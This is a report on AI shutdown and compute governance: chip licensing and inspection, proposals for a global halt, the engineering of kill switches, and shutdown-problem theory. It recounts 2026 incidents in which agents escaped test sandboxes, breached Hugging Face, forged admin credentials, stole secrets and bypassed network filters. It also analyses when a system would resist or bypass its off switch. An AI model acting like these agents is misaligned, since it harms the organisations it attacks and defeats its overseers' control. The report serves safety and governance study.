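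This makes the licensing office a target. A thief who stole its signing key could license any chip indefinitely, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down much of the world's AI. Spreading the power to sign across several offices makes both attacks harder. If any three of five offices can issue a licence, a thief needs three keys, and an attacker has to disable three offices to block renewals. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder still, but an attacker could then block every renewal by disabling one office. Longer licences also give the regulator more time to recover from an attack, but they make a deliberate halt slower.

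### How many chips to inspect

An inspector can catch a large training run by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose 1% of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those chips holds evidence of it. The chance that n randomly chosen chips all miss the run is 0.99^n, so checking 299 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part.

The number is the same whether the company has 100,000 chips or a million. Shavit assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year, so one person could verify this many in less than four months.

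The calculation depends on several assumptions, some of them hard to meet. It assumes that the inspector's list includes every chip the company used, because checks can't find chips that aren't on it. It also assumes that the sample is random across all the company's sites. If a company has 100 data centres of equal size and used one of them for the run, an inspector who checks 299 chips at a single random site has only a 1% chance of catching it. Finally, it assumes that the company can't swap chips or erase the evidence once it knows which chips the inspector has picked.

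Shavit's own formula drops the assumption that every chip involved holds evidence. If q is the share of chips that took part and w is the chance that such a chip saved a copy of the weights, the number of checks for a detection probability p is

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × w), with w = 1 − e^(−f × t)

Here f is the average number of copies per day and t is the number of days between rounds of inspection. With one copy every ten days and monthly inspections, w is 0.95, and the inspector needs 314 checks instead of 299. With one copy every 100 days, w falls to 0.26 and the number rises to 1,155. (The full formula also spreads the checks over several rounds if the run lasts longer than t.)

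The size of the run matters much more, because smaller runs take more checks to catch. Shavit estimated how many checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days, if the world had ten million H100 chips. A run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, slightly above California's threshold, would take around 6,000 checks. A run of about 10^25, the EU's threshold, would take around 77,000. Fewer chips are needed for such a run if they are faster, and for that case Shavit raised the second estimate to 232,000 checks and 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

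These numbers make inspection look practical only for runs well over the limit. Copies of the model saved before a run reaches the limit don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs of at least twice the limit, and a regulator who wants to catch smaller violations has to set the inspection threshold below the legal one. Several companies could also share a run so that each used only a small fraction of its own chips. An inspector would then have to treat them as a single owner.

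### Building an off switch before deciding to use it

MIRI's researchers want governments to be able to stop frontier AI development worldwide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish a Halt from an Off Switch. A Halt is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. It would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue without a catastrophe. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would make a Halt possible.

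Barnett and Scher expect that companies will soon build AI systems that far exceed human abilities without knowing how to control them, and that this would probably lead to human extinction. Most governments don't share this view and won't agree to a Halt now. But it could take years to find the chips, write the agreements and train the inspectors, so governments that wait until they are convinced may have no way to act. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the extinction forecast should want an Off Switch, because the same measures would help keep dangerous systems from terrorists and reduce tension between countries.

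They compare this plan, an Off Switch and a Halt, with three alternatives. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under the plan, medium if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and high if governments continue to regulate lightly or if the US government races to build advanced AI itself. These ratings are their own judgments, and someone who thinks AI will be easy to control would rate all four differently.

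The option-value argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the forecast. A government can build a fire service without believing that the city is about to burn. However, an Off Switch carries risks as well as a financial cost. Whoever controls it can use it for other reasons, and a government that already has one may use it on weaker evidence than it would have needed to justify building it. The argument's strength therefore depends on how well the switch's designers can limit its use.

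Barnett and colleagues list 35 interventions that could support a halt and grade how ready the technology was in July 2025:

| Target | No technological obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments; periodic inspections; constant monitoring of data centres | Moving chips into a few declared data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
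| Chip production | Watching for new factories; closing factories verifiably | Controls on equipment and materials; factory inspections | Verifying that new chips have the required controls |
| Use of computing | Compute thresholds; controls at data centres | Capability thresholds; deciding which sites to monitor; chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls built into chips; monitoring software; limits on consumer computers |
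| Other monitoring | Mandatory reporting; outside evaluations; espionage; whistleblowers | Safety and security inspections; in-house auditors | AI systems as auditors |
| Spread of models | Restricted access; limits on open release | Security for weights and research secrets | Models tied to certain chips; models that resist retraining |
| Research | Tracking researchers; rules against models helping with AI research | Banning some research; monitoring researchers' work | None |

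Fifteen of the 35 interventions had no technological obstacle, and many of those rely on people with the right to enter a building or demand a document. All three interventions that depend on governance features built into chips were in the last column. A government that wanted to prepare for a halt could therefore start with inspectors and records while engineers worked on the chips. An intervention with no technological obstacle can still be difficult to carry out. Closing a chip factory, for example, is technically simple but would cost its owner billions of dollars.

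Barnett and colleagues apply the list to five plans. In their Last-minute Wake-up plan, governments act only after AI has caused substantial harm, and then have to monitor computing worldwide at short notice. Their Chip Production Moratorium would stop the manufacture of new AI chips instead of policing how people use them. The other three come from other groups. *A Narrow Path* proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades, *Keep the Future Human* relies on hardware limits and stricter liability, and *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage. All five need substantial control over chips, and most need technology that was still in the last column.

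### Verification between rival states

A government can punish a company that refuses an inspection, but it can't punish another powerful state for refusing one. Shavit takes nuclear arms control as a model. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so under the Non-Proliferation Treaty international inspectors check what a country is using them for. Shavit assumes that a country might break the rules, but only if it can still appear to comply. Refusing an inspection would then count against it, as it would for a company in a financial audit.

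A 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues sorts ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need. Some, such as satellite images, tracking energy use and interviewing whistleblowers, need none from the suspected country. Inspections of data centres and chip factories need its permission, while location tracking and automatic reporting need rules about the hardware itself. Countries would probably start with the methods they can use alone. Satellite images can reveal a large new data centre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or running one for customers.

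The main advantage of a moratorium on chip production is that rivals can verify it without learning anything about each other's software. They only have to confirm that factories are closed, which they can do from satellite images and electricity use. But a moratorium leaves existing chips in use, and a country could train dangerous models on those. Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, so each year of delay would make a moratorium less effective.

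The United States and China are far from any of this. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also included regular talks and the incident channel. But according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

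Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would each first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff for the job. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for a notification. The United States would have struggled with the first condition in July, since the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet California's threshold for a report.

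Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models and keep human judgment in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

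That promise would be very hard to verify. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in half a second is involved in the decision, and satellites can't show whether the officer thought about it. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check because inspectors can count chips. But the two countries are also in dispute over chips. The United States tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. He still sees some value in the talks for building confidence.

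### Hidden chips and cheaper training

Chip controls don't work on hardware that nobody can find. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Smugglers have moved many more since. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

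Shavit replies that old chips matter less as new ones improve, and that hidden chips only allow training runs below a certain size to escape detection. But that size may be large. Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher, told Transformer that a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 in 116 days at full speed, or about 290 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Chips from one such shipment could therefore train a model that counts as a frontier model under SB 53 without appearing on any registry. The smugglers would still need a building with enough power, which gives investigators another way to find them.

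Better training methods make illicit training runs harder to catch. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years. The same smuggled chips could then train it in less than two weeks, and inspectors would need to make about 23 times as many checks to catch the run.

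Shavit proposes concentrating on the largest training runs, since they are the most likely to produce abilities that society hasn't had time to prepare for. This works for giving people a few years' warning but not for permanently banning a particular ability, because eventually anyone with a modest number of chips could train a model that has it. Copies of a trained model's weights can also run on hardware that nobody monitors.

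Barnett and colleagues therefore include restrictions on research that would reduce the computing power needed for training. They also suggest that governments might have to monitor consumer computers if dangerous AI came to need very little computing power. These measures would greatly expand what a halt requires. Restricting research would affect everyone who studies the subject, not just the few dozen companies affected by a limit on large data centres.

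### Surveillance and concentrated power

To limit what inspectors learn, Shavit would show them hashes and test results instead of a company's data. The scheme does not cover personal computers, and it depends on the continuing consent of the country or company under inspection. But Shavit's registry would still show governments who owns the world's most powerful chips, and a regulator with licensing power could refuse to renew the licence of a newspaper or a political opponent. An international agreement could reduce this danger by requiring officials from rival countries to sign each licence, although any of them might then delay renewals to win an unrelated dispute.

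MIRI's list goes much further, including espionage, tracking the location and employer of important researchers, and monitoring researchers' computers. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand governments' authority over AI development. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting authoritarian regime as medium even in their preferred scenario.

Their defence is that acting early would let governments intrude less. Governments that control a small number of large data centres now may not have to search for dangerous models on millions of computers later. This is a good argument for tracking chips, which mostly reduces the privacy of large companies. It is a much less convincing argument for tracking researchers, because a government that can follow scientists to enforce a ban on AI research can follow them for any other reason.

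## Shutting down a model that one company runs

A model is easiest to stop when its weights have never left machines that its developer owns or rents. The developer knows, or should know, where the weights are, and has a contract with every host. It doesn't need the cooperation of rivals, foreign governments or anonymous downloaders. Unreleased research models are in this position. One of them was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI still took more than a week to shut down every version of it.

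### The stop, step by step

If a company's agents have started breaking into other organisations' computers and the company wants to stop the model that runs them, almost every step it can take leaves something running.

1. **Detect the problem.** Until a monitor or a person notices that something is wrong, everything keeps running.
2. **Decide to stop.** Somebody with authority has to judge that the alarm is real and worth the disruption. The agents keep working in the meantime.
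3. **Revoke access keys.** Customers can no longer send requests, and agents lose the passwords they use on other systems. Requests in progress continue, and so does any use by staff who reach the model another way. In July some of OpenAI's agents had the means to create new administrator credentials for themselves, so deleting the old ones would not have locked them out.
4. **Stop inference.** Without the servers that compute the model's outputs, no agent can choose its next action. But an agent also includes ordinary software, called a harness, that connects the model to files, accounts and tools, as Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains. The harness can still carry out the last instruction it received.
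5. **End running agents and the tasks they have started elsewhere.** If an agent has sent a payment instruction to a bank, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out. OpenAI's agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. OpenAI could stop the agents sending the commands, but the program was on another company's machines.
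6. **Halt training.** Training is a separate job, so withdrawing a model from customers doesn't affect it. Halting one training run leaves the versions saved earlier and any other models that the company built from them.
7. **Isolate the cluster.** Disconnecting a group of machines from the internet and the rest of the company stops agents from reaching anything new. Inside the cluster, they can keep computing.
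8. **Cut the power.** This ends all computing in the building, including unrelated work. Cutting only the grid connection may achieve nothing, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events, according to Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. Copies in other buildings also keep running.
9. **Preserve the weights and logs.** Investigators need them, but anyone who can reach the saved weights can start the model again. OpenAI moved the affected weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. Anything held only in a machine's memory disappears with the power, so this work has to begin before anyone cuts it.
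10. **Confirm the stop.** Someone has to check that every copy has stopped, including any that isn't on the company's own list.

The order can change. If agents are attacking someone else, isolating the cluster first may be best, because it cuts off their access to the victim and leaves the machines' memory intact for investigators. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advised in August that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models, Gulf News reported. Ending the agents' own processes may not be enough.

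### Milder measures than a full shutdown

A full shutdown also stops the hospital's patient software, so legislators have looked for milder measures. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a model (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). California's November report recommends the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, according to UA.News.

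Throttling limits how many requests a model can handle or how much computing power it can use, which gives people more time to respond. OpenAI's agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several clusters. If their speed depended entirely on computing power, cutting that power to a tenth would have stretched this to about five days. But OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its agents, so the extra time alone would not have been enough to stop them from getting that access.

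A company can also disable one capability, such as web access, and leave the rest of the model working. This works only if the company finds every route to that capability. In early July, after agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied software packages, OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

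Falling back to an earlier version keeps a service available, but it only helps if the fault is in the newer model. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Replacing the model without removing the keys and code would have left the same route to administrator access open.

To choose the least restrictive measure, a company needs some understanding of what has gone wrong, which it often lacks in the first hour. A full shutdown requires much less understanding. When the cause is unclear, the company should stop more than seems necessary and restore services as it rules out causes. A bank that uses the model also needs its own plan. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer, told TechTarget that companies asking vendors for such controls should work out how, when and at what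 level to use them.

### How often an off switch fails

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI shutdown systems with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, measures rarely needed systems by their probability of failure on demand. A stop that fails once in every 100 times it is needed has a probability of 0.01.

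Suppose a company has three ways to stop a model: a command to the servers, a network cut-off and a power cut-off. Each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But the failures may share a cause. Perhaps the same administrator account controls all three, or the only engineer who knows how to use them is asleep. Engineers call the share of failures with a common cause β. With a failure probability p for each layer, the chance that all three fail is approximately

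βp + ((1 − β)p)³

If β is 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand. The stop is a thousand times more likely to fail than in the simple calculation, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change the result, but reducing β to 1% would lower it to about one in 10,000.

Companies can easily overlook a single failure that would disable both a system and the tools used to control it. When Facebook's network failed in October 2021, the failure also disabled internal tools that its engineers would normally have used to repair the network. If an AI company's stop command travels over the same network as its model, a network failure during an attack could block the command when the company most needs it.

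The figure of one in 100 is only an assumption, and no AI company appears to have published a failure rate for its off switch. Engineers can count how often a valve sticks, but an AI company's off switch is mostly software, and a design mistake in it will cause the same failure every time the same conditions arise. A claimed failure probability of one in a million would be beyond the highest safety level in IEC 61508, which covers probabilities down to one in 100,000.

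### Designing the switch

The model must not be able to reach the system that stops it. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from a company password store, including credentials for the cybersecurity monitoring tool that had raised an alarm less than three hours earlier. OpenAI didn't report that the agents used the credentials to interfere with the tool. But if the credentials for the stop command had been in the same store, the agents could have read those too. The stop system needs its own accounts, network and staff access, which would also reduce β.

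A safe system should stop when it loses its control signal. For example, every server running the model could require a signed message each minute to keep running, and shut down after missing three. An agent that blocked the messages would stop itself. But an ordinary fault that interrupted them would also stop the model, a disadvantage shared by chip licences that expire quickly.

Safety engineers often reduce false alarms by using three separate channels and stopping the system only when at least two signal a stop. Suppose each channel independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month and a 1% chance of failing when a stop is needed. If any one channel could stop the model, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown would be about 3% a month. Requiring two reduces that to about 0.03%, but raises the chance that a needed stop fails from one in a million to about one in 3,400. A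 company has to choose between these risks, and one that loses money with every false alarm will be tempted to accept too high a risk that the stop fails.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop to override every other function and stay in force until someone deliberately resets it. Resetting it must not restart the machine. For an AI model, this means clearing an alarm should not automatically restore the agents' access or resume a training run. Under the standard, an emergency stop supplements other safeguards and must not replace them.

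Finally, somebody has to test the stop regularly, because a broken one looks the same as a working one until someone uses it. If hidden faults break a layer λ times a year and the company tests it every T years, the layer is broken for roughly

λ × T / 2

of the time, since a fault appears on average halfway between two tests. With one fault every ten years and an annual test, the layer fails about one demand in 20. Reaching one in 100 takes a test about every ten weeks. AI companies change their software constantly, so one fault a year may be a better guess, and the company would then have to test the layer every week.

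### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million before it could stop its own trading software. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician updating the software failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, an obsolete function on that server began sending orders to buy and sell shares, and it kept sending them after customers' orders had been filled. The system sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 from customers. Investors had to rescue Knight within days.

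Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived. Once trading began, the firm had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers tried to diagnose the problem while the system kept trading. They made the losses worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the obsolete function start there too.

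If Knight had stopped all trading at 9:35, it would have lost some customers and had a day of bad press, but it would probably have survived as an independent company. An automatic limit could have stopped trading before anyone understood the fault. Knight had set limits on its financial exposure but hadn't connected them to anything that could stop the orders.

### The delays of 2026

The record of the Hugging Face attack shows a longer series of missed chances. OpenAI published most of the dates in its technical report on the incident.

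| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | 46 before |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it | 14 before |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | 6 before |
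| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | 0–2 after |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | 5 after |
| July 19 | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 after |
| July 20 | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers | 9 after |
| July 23 | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using the model's family | 12 after |
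| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives | 14 after |
| July 29 | OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family | 18 after |

OpenAI learned of its role partly by accident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

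On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 Universal Time, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time the agents read the 956 secrets, took control of one of the machines hosting their test environment and created an administrator account. The full shutdown took much longer. The version that OpenAI found on July 29 had little traffic, which may explain why staff missed it on July 23, but even a copy with little traffic can be dangerous.

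Outsiders have checked only part of this timeline. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine events from July 7 to July 13. That period includes the attack but excludes the June alert, the five and a half hours on July 19 and the shutdown. Almost all the evidence on how quickly OpenAI responded therefore comes from OpenAI.

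Anthropic had a similar problem. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least three months therefore passed between the earliest incidents and their disclosure, though Anthropic may have discovered some of them sooner.

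### What the companies did stop

Both companies later halted work on a much larger scale. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks. The pause covered training of its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

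OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, and by September 25 it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

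These pauses show that a company can halt its most valuable work when its leaders want to, even while competing. They are weaker evidence that it could do so in an emergency. The companies chose what to pause and when, and in a planned pause they can wait for a convenient moment to save a training run. Anthropic came closer to an emergency stop in June, when it withdrew two models from every customer because of the government's export controls. But that tested only its control over customers' access, since no agents were trying to get around it.

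### A failure to decide

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) argues that OpenAI missed warning signs despite having evidence of suspicious behaviour. The timeline supports this. On June 27 a monitor detected the activity, and responders traced it to the right test. They could have ended the test based on what they knew, but the on-call staff didn't think it was necessary. On July 5 they had even more evidence, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

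Stopping only the June test might not have prevented the attack, because agents in later tests carried it out. Pausing all such tests until someone had explained the messages probably would have prevented it. The missing safeguard in June was therefore a rule to stop testing by default when nobody could explain an alert.

Detection failed later, as no alert led OpenAI to intervene while its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. The switch was also incomplete, and OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt tests across the whole company by type of agent, workload or task. If responders had already had a working tool like this, they might have found the last version before July 29.

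OpenAI's new procedure deals with all three problems. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page. On July 19, a 30-minute limit starting at the first alert would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the company's secrets.

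OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI was testing its new monitor on an attack it already understood. A page also helps only if staff respond well, as the June alert showed. The 30-minute rule is probably the more important change, if staff follow it when the alert concerns an expensive training run a week before a launch.

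In a broader study of 1,213 AI incidents, Oren Perez found that about 80% had no usable way to stop the system, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. In four out of five of those cases, the missing part was legal rather than technical. If these proportions are right, better engineering alone would have provided a usable stop in only about 190 of the roughly 970 incidents that lacked one.

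### Drills and containment protocols

No AI company appears to have published the results of a full shutdown drill or a measured time to stop a frontier model. The closest thing to a public measurement comes from OpenAI's account of events in July. OpenAI began a stop five and a half hours after an alert, then reported that it had shut down a model family and found six days later that it had missed a version. A company that had practised might do much better, but outsiders cannot know.

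Homeland Security News Wire's article proposes "stand-down drills" for any organization considering AI agents. The organization tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. It must also test agents working as a team, because individual tests can miss what they do together. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a drill that stops a single agent would be poor preparation for a similar incident.

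California may require something similar. The state's November report recommends that developers write risk-containment protocols for shutting down their models and have those protocols verified, according to the Governor of California. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would have to show that they can shut down a model in an emergency. Al Bayan reported that the protocols would cover halting training, disabling agents, restricting access and coordinating with cloud providers, and that independent bodies would test them periodically. The tests would check whether a model can resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

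The developer would have the first responsibility for containing a problem, and the state would order a shutdown only if the developer failed or refused to act. This is sensible because the developer's engineers know the system and can act sooner than officials. When legislators return on December 7, they can introduce bills to enact the recommendations.

A useful test would measure more than whether the model stops answering customers. The outside body could send a simulated alert at an inconvenient hour and time how long it takes for staff to decide to stop the model, for the last agent to lose its credentials and for the company to declare the stop complete. It could also ask one trusted employee to secretly start an extra, lightly used copy of the model beforehand. If the company declared the stop complete while that copy was still running, it would have repeated OpenAI's mistake of July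 23.

Even a good drill provides limited evidence. By the same calculation used for model evaluations, a company would need 299 drills without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its stop fails less than once in 100 uses. Weekly drills would take almost six years to reach that number, and the system would have changed many times by then. Companies could automatically test individual layers every day on a small share of their machines, which would produce 299 results in ten months. They would still need occasional full drills to find shared causes of failure that single-layer tests miss, such as one administrator account that controls every layer.

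## Whether an AI system will let itself be switched off

A company can pass a shutdown drill with a model that does nothing to prevent the stop. A more capable system could have a reason to prevent it, because being switched off would make most goals harder to achieve. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot in his example could have this reason without fearing death. If it compares plans by how likely each is to end with coffee, a plan in which someone switches it off halfway will score badly.

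In this theory, a system "prefers" one option to another if it reliably picks the first, whether or not it has anything like a wish. The preference is dangerous only if the system can act on it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that can't stop anyone from shutting it down. An agent with access to the web could disable its switch, copy itself to new servers, or make promises and threats to the people trying to stop it.

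*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a more general argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which treats being off as a state the system cannot leave. In a simplified version, a system can end up in any of ten states, one of which is off, and its goal is equally likely to favour any of them. There is then a nine in ten chance that its goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

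But developers don't pick a system's goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would set back many of the others. He also points out that training carries over to new situations, just as someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about albino ones. Turner's argument is a good reason not to take a system's cooperation for granted, but we can't infer from it how often real systems would resist being switched off.

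### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to give a system a reason to cooperate. It models a robot choosing whether to take an action worth U to a human. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for her, but it isn't given the value of U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

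Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)]

This is never less than either alternative. It is strictly more whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. It expects the action to help but sees a 31% chance that it will do harm. For a normal distribution,

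E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) = 1 × 0.691 + 2 × 0.352 ≈ 1.40

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. Acting at once is worth only 1. The extra 0.40 is the value of having someone who stops the harmful actions.

Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, however much is at stake, she sometimes stops good actions and allows bad ones. A human who was always wrong would make waiting worth 1 − 1.396 = −0.396, so in general waiting is worth

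(1 − e) × 1.396 + e × (−0.396) ≈ 1.40 − 1.79e

This falls below 1 when e is above roughly 22%, and the robot then prefers to act without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a higher β means worse judgment. With the same belief about U, the robot is indifferent between waiting and acting when β is 2. The human is then wrong about 31% of the time, but many of her mistakes have minor consequences. If people instead made most of their mistakes in high-stakes emergencies, the robot would stop deferring at an error rate below 22%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

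The incentive to wait also disappears as the robot becomes more certain. The table keeps the mean at 1 and the error rate independent of the stakes:

| Standard deviation of U | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which the robot prefers to act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.15 | 35% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.4% |

In the last row, a human who is right 99% of the time isn't reliable enough for the robot to wait. Designers sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the calculation uses the robot's own confidence, so an overconfident robot will also ignore a competent adult.

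Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure of what people want to be much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if the robot has other ways to learn about U, it might disable the switch, use them, and then decide for itself.

### Wrong goals and private information

The off-switch game assumes that the robot is trying to maximise the human's utility, even if it is unsure what that is. Ryan Carey relaxed this assumption in 2018, according to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). If developers describe the goal wrongly, the robot can be uncertain about the wrong thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an imaginary system that maximises people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. The system would want to learn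 whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would not consider an attempt to switch it off to be relevant information.

Garber and colleagues keep the shared goal and the perfectly rational human, and change only what each side knows. In their main example, an assistant has code that would delete some files on a human's computer. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

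| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, it bypasses the human half the time, but the average payoff for both rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

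Telling the human more can backfire by making the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When she knows the full number, the assistant's best policy is to run one of the two kinds of code without asking. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the human more messages, can also reduce how often it asks.

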